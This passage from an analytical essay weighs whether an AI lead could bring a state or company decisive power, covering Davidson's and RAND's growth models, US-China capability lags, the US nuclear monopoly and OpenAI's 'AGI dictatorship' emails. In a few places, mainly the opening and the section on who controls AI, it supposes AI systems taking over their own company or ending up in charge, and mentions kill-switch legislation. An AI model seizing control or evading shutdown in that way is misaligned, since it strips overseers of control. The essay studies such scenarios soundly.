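He still thought a decisive lead was possible, and probably more likely than in the past. A single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the takeoff might get one. He expected such a company to take over the American government from inside, through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than fight it. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had taken over the company first.

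To turn a lead in research into a lead in weapons, the leader would have to design new weapons, manufacture them in large numbers and deploy them within the few months of its lead, without provoking an attack. The weapons would also have to work almost perfectly the first time if the rival had nuclear weapons. A surprise attack that destroyed 99% of a rival's 300 warheads would leave three, each able to destroy the centre of a large city. Some of the warheads are likely to be on submarines, which are hard to find. A superintelligence might be able to find them, shoot down missiles reliably or disable the systems that send launch orders, so nuclear deterrence may not last forever. But the leader's government would have to risk its cities on a system that nobody had used in a war.

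The rival could also act before this happens. Data centres are large, stay in one place and use a great deal of electricity, which makes them good targets for sabotage. A government that expected to be defenceless in a year would have a strong motive to attack them while it still could, so being visibly close to winning becomes more dangerous as more people believe premise 4.

Deterrence offers much less protection against being outgrown. No government is likely to threaten nuclear war because another country's economy is growing at 20% a year while its own grows at 5%. A leader could therefore become dominant through trade and investment without doing anything that would justify a war.

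### Growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He considers only economic growth, not military action, and describes his conclusions as tentative.

In recent history, economic growth has been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it would still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

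AI could change this by supplying labour. A country can use its income to build more factories, but it can't use it to manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. This is close to the loop that Karnofsky thinks drove growth before richer societies stopped having more children. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

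Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output at time t, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this equation an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, their paths look like this:

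| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

If both countries had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 67%. The leader's output in the equation becomes infinite at time 50, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

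The follower here is like Kokotajlo's second car. At time 50 it reaches an output of 2, where the leader began, and if nothing stops it, it will follow the leader's path exactly, always 50 units of time behind. Because the path gets steeper, this fixed delay produces a rapidly growing gap in output.

A fixed delay can therefore create a huge gap even if nobody seeks dominance. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this idea to poor countries. In its central scenario, rich countries automate their economies over 15 years and everyone else follows ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's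 in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

But a country whose only disadvantage is adopting AI later can catch up. If the boost from AI eventually fades, the follower keeps growing quickly after the leader has slowed down, and the gap closes. To stay dominant, the leader has to use its head start to gain a lasting advantage.

Growth is also far from certain to speed up this much. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate it significantly. According to Coefficient Giving, most mainstream economists put AI's effect at tenths of a percentage point, and even in a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% a year in 2050. At that rate, output would double about every 14 years. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority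 of world output, which means growth of around 40% a year. Even Coefficient Giving's own figure for a fully automated economy, 18%, would be too slow.

The biggest uncertainty is probably robots. If AI could do only mental work, people would still have to do the physical work, and the supply of people would limit growth as it does now. Davidson's argument depends on machines that can build and run factories, including the factories that make more machines. He thinks the amount of such equipment could eventually double in weeks, but he estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI.

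### Trade, copying and the 51%

The equation treats each country as if it were alone, but even if growth does accelerate, countries that trade with each other would grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got advanced AI at once and the others traded among themselves, their bloc would start with about 75% of world output and outgrow America. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

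Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is a little generous, because Britain's share must have started at 12.5% or less to rise eightfold, and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. His other route, in which the United States and its allies together outgrow everyone else, looks more realistic, since they already produce more than half of world output. But the members of that coalition would have to agree on what to do.

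No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, and if America cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the loss could be brief. Suppose a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy were doubling every year, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

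His reply works only if both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the others fall to half of theirs, the two sides end up equal and the leader loses its majority. The leader might well lose a larger share, since it would be cutting itself off from everyone, whereas the others could still trade among themselves.

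The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Copying is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. AI is hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph showing that the model's performance improved with more computing time was alone enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A rival can train its own models on the output of any model that a company sells access to, and it can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

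The leader's companies would want to spread the technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth much more when combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to make new kinds of robots with the machines already in German factories. The American companies would earn a great deal, but the robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading this way, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese AI instead.

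So a country has to give up some wealth to become dominant. Davidson thinks a government might do this if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI to run the state, or if a bloc of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended the existing export controls on AI chips. Otherwise he expects a lot of copying. He says he is least certain about this, because nobody knows how fast technology will spread after AGI or how hard governments will try to stop it.

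AI might speed up invention more than it speeds up copying. If one country's AI could design a new machine every week, and engineers elsewhere still took a year to understand each one, they would always be studying obsolete machines. But followers with capable AI could use it to copy faster too, so a country whose AI is six months behind is much better placed to copy than a country with none.

A coalition that outgrew everyone else might also set a precedent for excluding some of its own members. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't think this worry would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He also doesn't think it would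 stop a bloc that shared an ideology such as democracy. History might be a reason for more scepticism about such blocs, since countries that shared an ideology have often disagreed about who should lead.

He concludes that the leading country in AI, or a bloc around it, could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower income for a while, and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He doesn't know whether any country will do so.

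### Sunlight and factories

A leader that outgrew everyone else might still lose its position when technology reached its limits and the followers caught up. Davidson suggests that it could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that controlled most of the rest could have an advantage that others couldn't remove by copying its technology.

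Davidson separates two versions of the idea. In the weaker version, countries claim space in proportion to their economies, so a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system and becomes no more dominant. But a country that had 90% of output because of a temporary lead in technology could turn it into a permanent 90% share of resources. In the stronger version, whoever arrives first takes nearly everything, so a country with 60% of output gets more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. The other countries would have strong reasons to object, and they would still have their weapons and 40% of the world's output.

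A single company would have a much harder time. Suppose it had the only advanced AI in the world for nine months, along with $1 trillion of robots and factories. The rest of the world's productive equipment is worth about $400 trillion. To overtake that in nine months, the company's equipment would have to double every month, growing from $1 trillion to $512 trillion. The government would also have to let it happen. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected equipment to take about a year to double. He later added that it is more plausible if the company first has an intelligence explosion in software, since it would then have much better AI to design the factories.

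### RAND's model of a lead that grows

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tries to specify when a lead will grow and when it will shrink. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until, barring a large outside shock, nothing the follower could do would restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes an ability to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

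The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity it has in chips, data centres and power. Leaving out the head start that the leader gets at the beginning, and writing a, b and c for the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink if left alone, the gaps change each year as follows:

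change in x = ax + βz

change in z = ρx + bz − τ(z − h)⁺

change in h = μy + ch

Copying and imitation make b and c negative, so the gaps in deployment and hardware tend to close. Copying also lowers a, and if a is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years. But a can also be positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The number β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, ρ how far better AI leads to wider use, and μ how much of the income gap, y, turns into extra hardware. The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, and it slows deployment when the leader doesn't have enough hardware.

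All the gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two blocs. A threefold lead becomes ninefold after one doubling and 81-fold after two. This is why outcomes in the model tend to be either fairly mild or extreme.

A lead can grow even if a is negative. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ is larger than ab. Suppose copying is fast enough to halve the gaps in technology and deployment every three and a half years, so that a and b are both −0.2 and ab is 0.04. The lead still grows if β and ρ are both slightly above 0.2. Wider use of AI makes it better, which leads to wider use, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel.

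When hardware runs short, the loop changes, and the leader has to earn more income, spend it on chips and data centres, use more AI and learn from that use. If other investment also adjusts quickly, the lead grows when βμ is larger than a(c + μ). With a and c both at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β would have to be above 0.6. Scarce hardware usually makes it harder for a lead to grow, but if the leader reinvests enough, the scarcity holds back the follower instead.

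There are four cases in all, because hardware can be plentiful or scarce, and investment in other kinds of capital, such as ordinary machines and buildings, can be fast or slow:

- With plentiful hardware and fast investment, the loop between technology and deployment decides whether the lead grows, and any productivity advantage quickly becomes an income advantage.
- With plentiful hardware and slow investment, the same loop decides the outcome, but the income gap takes longer to appear.
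- With scarce hardware and fast investment, the leader's growth depends on whether its extra income relieves the shortage quickly enough.
- With scarce hardware and slow investment, every step takes longer, and the lead grows only if the delayed effects reinforce each other strongly enough to overcome copying.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. He based some of the ranges on history, such as the spread of smartphones for b. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he let them take any value from 0 to 1.

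On average, the lead tends to disappear in about 21% of the runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28%, the incomes were diverging, but after 20 years the leader's was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start made little difference to whether the lead grew, but it made a hundredfold gap more likely. With slow investment, for example, the share of runs that reached that gap rose from 39% after a three-month head start to 58% after a two-year one.

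In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma says these results show that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". But the results depend heavily on the range he assumed for a, −0.30 to 0.50. He chose values evenly across this range, so about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths, had a positive a, which in this model always makes the lead grow. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (5–6%) reached it, and more than half converged.

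A hundredfold gap within 20 years appears in about 78% of the runs where AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough to outweigh copying, but is rare in the other runs. The figure of 51% therefore mostly reflects how many runs of each kind Sytsma included. The top of his range for a comes from a rough calculation. He supposed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader after copying. He based the half partly on earlier estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress, but he assumed the quarter, which measures the effect of copying, without such evidence.

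In 80 of the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, the leader got there by reinvesting in hardware, and in the other two it relied on the development flywheel alone. As deployment grows, the leader usually runs short of chips, and from then on the outcome depends on whether it can pay for more. According to Sytsma's article, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest run with an explosion took three years.

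### Intervening before the gap is too wide

Sytsma also tested how a follower could respond. In the runs that had ended with a hundredfold gap, he went back to the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's and changed some of the numbers. One set of changes, "full-stack denial", represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and on the supplies needed to build data centres. Another, "ecosystem containment", represents attempts to use technical standards or government purchasing rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

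Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of the runs with one. Strong containment prevented it in 19% and 1%, respectively. The 93% is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 80 runs. The difference still makes sense, because chip controls disrupt the loop between income and hardware but do little to stop an AI that is already improving itself.

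Acting earlier helped most in runs with an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented about 25% of the extreme outcomes if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That is true of weaker measures and of intelligence explosions, but in the other runs strong denial worked about equally well from any of the early starting points.

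It is also hard to see how a follower could slow the leader down in practice, since the leader is richer, has better AI and may control much of the supply chain. The model simply assumes that the follower has this power. In the real world, the country that is ahead is often the one able to restrict chips.

### The assumptions behind the hundredfold gap

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. It can replace people at any task, so a shortage of workers never limits the gains from adding more AI. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that extra AI adds less to output while human labour is still needed, which weakens the feedback. A decisive advantage remains possible, but its timing may change. He didn't rerun the 4,000 simulations with the relaxed assumption.

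He also assumes that the AI reliably does what its operators want. The model includes no accidents, no misuse, and no AI that escapes human control. This matters most in the runs with an intelligence explosion, where AI improves fastest and where almost all of the hundredfold gaps occur. Because the model assumes premise 5 of the race argument, that the builder controls the AI, its results can't be evidence for that premise.

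In the model, the two blocs don't trade goods or services, and there are no other countries to form alliances. The rate of copying is constant, although in practice followers may copy faster when they have more to copy. If so, Sytsma notes, a gap that would have grown without limit might level off at a very large size. The model also leaves out cases like Davidson's German factories, because the follower never gets to use the leader's AI.

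Finally, the model measures income and does not directly measure military power. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income could certainly buy a lot of military power. If it spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual output. But Sytsma leaves open whether this much wealth would lead to political or military dominance, which he says depends on institutions, deterrence and government choices. The follower would usually have about ten years' warning of the gap, and if it started with nuclear weapons, it would probably still have them.

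## Do leads in AI last, and do they turn into power?

Davidson and Sytsma both found that what happens to a lead depends heavily on how fast followers can copy, but neither had good evidence about that speed. More than three years of AI test results now bear on the question. They come from a period of fairly ordinary competition, so they are better evidence about premise 3 today than about what would happen during an intelligence explosion.

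### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

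Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model overtakes its own older one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and together the two models kept the company ahead for 194 days in a row.

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that American developers had built every model at the frontier, meaning the most capable at the time, since 2023. Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The United States has therefore kept a short lead over China throughout that period, even though individual companies have lost theirs quickly.

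Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. To measure how far such open-weight models trailed closed ones, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The average gap in score was eight points. Epoch AI says the top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so eight points is a little over six months of progress. That makes the six-month estimate look more realistic. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models.

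In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older American models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On one simulated attack on a computer network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack, falling short of a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models had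 made in April.

Later tests suggest that they have not matched it quickly. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the overall gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened.

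Other measures give a very different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. About a month later, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index that Tom's Hardware cites and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%. These percentages depend on how hard the tests are, because an easy test can't separate the best model from one that is merely good enough. For example, when Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

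Public figures disagree about how far the US leads China in AI. In *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, Tuquero (2026) checked the president's claim against estimates that included six months from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and "nanoseconds" from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wanted permission to sell more chips to China.

### A sixteenfold advantage worth thirteen months

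The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

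A sixteenfold advantage in computing power produces such a short lead because each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If progress depends on the logarithm of computing power, and 16 times as much is worth 13 months, then four times as much is worth six and a half months. On this reasoning, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

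The estimate rests on little evidence, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. They might instead be using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation, because American laboratories can run more experiments and adopt Chinese discoveries too. It thinks copying in the broad sense may be worth more than six and a half months, since a follower can also wait for training data to get cheaper, read about techniques that work, or steal them.

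Copying makes it hard for the United States to pull away, because China can stay close with little effort. But it is also hard for China to overtake by copying, since getting in front would require it to do more of the work itself. If the leader slowed down, a follower that depended on copying it would have less to copy and would slow down too, at least until it caught up. This weakens the race argument's claim that any delay hands the lead to the rival.

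### Seven months behind, and nearly six years behind

A lag can stay the same in months while the gap in ability grows, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year on Epoch's index before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. A country seven months behind therefore used to trail by about five points and now trails by about nine.

All of the measured lags also show only how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal when everyone advances at the same steady pace, but they can be very different if only the leader speeds up.

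Suppose two countries both gain 15 points a year and one is seven months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and starts gaining 150 points a year. Seven months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, so it is still seven months behind if the gap is measured by when the leader passed that level. But the leader is now 87.5 points ahead, and at its old pace the follower would need almost six years to reach the leader's current level.

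A steady lag therefore doesn't prove that nobody can pull far ahead, and the published figures might not show the leader pulling away until after it had started. The delay might be longer if the leader kept its best models to itself. ChinaTalk already adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

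Unlike the second car, the follower in this example never speeds up. If the follower automates its research too, the leader has about seven months to use its much better AI before the follower starts to accelerate. The record since 2023 can't show whether that would be enough.

A follower can become dangerous without catching up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker needs a model that can beat the victim's defences, and that model may be much weaker than the best in the world. But a lead does give defenders with access to the best models time to find and repair weaknesses first.

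### Does power come from inventing or adopting?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. He therefore thinks people who focus on the frontier mostly overlook what matters more, which is how widely a technology is used. General-purpose technologies can improve work in almost every industry. Ding thinks these gains are larger than the monopoly profits a country earns by inventing first in a few fast-growing industries, which the usual account of how great powers rise emphasizes. The gains take decades to arrive, because firms have to redesign what they do and train people to do it. To spread the technology, a country needs a large number of competent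 engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

He illustrates this with the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the science in some of the most exciting new industries and by 1913 made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts. British engineers had pioneered many of the tools, but American manufacturers used them more widely, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on standard parts, so a technique that worked in one factory was easier to use in others.

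America also had a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials, so it is hard to know how much of its rise came from adoption. And Ding's theory explains economic growth over decades, while the control claim often concerns military power over months or years. Leadership in one industry can affect military power on that shorter timescale. During the First World War, Germany's chemical industry made the nitrates for its explosives after the British blockade had cut off imports from Chile. This helped Germany fight for longer, though it still lost.

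Applied to AI, the theory implies that a seven-month lead in the best model matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices make good use of a decent one. Recorded Future, a security company, similarly judged in 2025 that diffusion would "very likely" decide which country benefits most from AI, but that it was unclear whether America or China was ahead in diffusion. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming for this kind of broad use, not AGI.

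The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Even if a model improves in a month, a hospital still has to find out whether it is safe. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control of most of the process.

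The figures for firms mostly fit this picture so far. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take more than four years for half of all firms to use it. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

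Firms also don't have to use models from their own country. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents to run other companies, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from Shanghai. Its founder would have preferred Anthropic's models if cost were not an issue. If using Chinese models made America more productive, the gain would come partly from Chinese inventions, much as America once benefited from British machine tools.

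People who expect AGI to break the historical pattern have two main replies. One is that adoption is slow because it depends on people. A machine that could learn a job as a new employee does would need far less reorganisation around it, and could do much of the reorganising itself. The other, which the AI Futures Project makes in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), is that AI can change the world without spreading through the whole economy. An AI company can use its own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them or regulators to approve them.

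The second reply is stronger, because AI research is mostly software work and AI companies are more willing than other customers to use their own products. The first depends on AI learning from experience, which it seemed unable to do until recently. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from it. Newer models may do better. But even if research became very fast, the leader would still have to build what its AI had designed. The same newsletter describes an essay in which two Epoch researchers, JS Denain and Anson Ho, complain that predictions of this kind often lack serious analysis of how hard the promised technologies are to build.

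Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that America should defend its lead in computing power. It would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, but it could still be right. If it is, AI may shift power faster than the decades-long transitions Ding describes, and something like a new weapon would be a better comparison.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Nobody has come closer to the kind of advantage the control claim describes, and the United States didn't use it to rule the world.

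The United States did get something from its monopoly on atomic bombs. The bombs hastened the end of the war with Japan, though historians still argue about how much. Afterwards they reassured Western European governments while America's armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. They may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one. They did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. B-29s had dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones sent to Britain had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

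The monopoly was also much weaker than it looked. America had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg. None of them was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe.

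Some people wanted the United States to use its advantage while it lasted, for much the same reason that Li Si gave the king of Qin. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Truman had moral as well as practical objections. During the Berlin blockade he told advisers that the bomb wasn't a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. So the United States lacked both the means and the will to dominate, and it is hard to know what it would have done if it had had a thousand bombs.

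The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the Central Intelligence Agency expected. In July 1949 the agency thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, whose design Soviet intelligence had obtained from spies including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so without it the American lead might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Copying seems to matter more in AI, where it may already have halved the lead.

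AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead more powerful. The owner of a trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium that took months to produce. AI can also help to design better AI and could make its owner richer, while a government can do little with a bomb except threaten to destroy things.

Other differences favour the followers. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack between 1945 and 1949, but Russia and China have them now. The American government owned every bomb and tried to keep the designs secret, whereas AI companies sell access to their models worldwide and some give them away. Today's rival also already has the AI that the leader had about half a year ago, which is enough for most purposes.

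Truman could also be confident that any bombs he left in storage would stay there. AI companies have less reason to be confident about their models, some of which have already behaved in ways El Financiero calls unpredictable and disturbing.

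## Who would be in control, and could control last?

Premise 5 of the race argument is that whoever builds transformative AI controls it and can keep control. "Whoever" could mean a state, a company, or a small group inside either one. It could also mean nobody, if the AI ends up in charge. Politicians who use the argument nearly always have a state in mind, usually their own. But if "America" or "China" controlled the most powerful AI, almost none of the people there would have any say in what the AI did.

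### Does the state control its companies?

The American government owned its atomic bombs after the war, but the leading AI models belong to private companies. The government could probably take them over, since it has courts and an army, and the companies' enormous data centres are hard to hide. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, expected the government to become involved eventually, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. In July 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory, Musk sent Brockman an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company that also worked on hardware in 2018, and later become a "Government project (when: ??)".

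More than nine years later, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of suspending or shutting down their systems in an emergency (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Such a law would help only if officials recognised the emergency in time, and they might have to rely on the company's engineers, or on the AI, to tell them about it.

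Control of a state also passes from one person to another. A president whose country wins the race could lose the next election and have to hand the AI to an opponent. If the people in office feared this enough, they might use the AI to stay in power.

### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI's founders had this worry about one another, and Musk had it earlier about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. By the summer of 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars to build AGI, and they began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He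 wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or perhaps 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and said he would then have a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him of his own fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also asked Sam Altman, the fourth person in the negotiation, why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so had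 seemed "so hubristic". Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough.

OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, and it chose which ones to include and which parts to black out. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* nevertheless describes the quarrel in much the same way. All four men wanted to keep a rival from controlling AGI, but they couldn't agree which of them to trust with it.

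Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. Musk's view looked better in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had more power than the board that formally controlled the company, but only because OpenAI needed them, which would no longer be true if AI could do their work.

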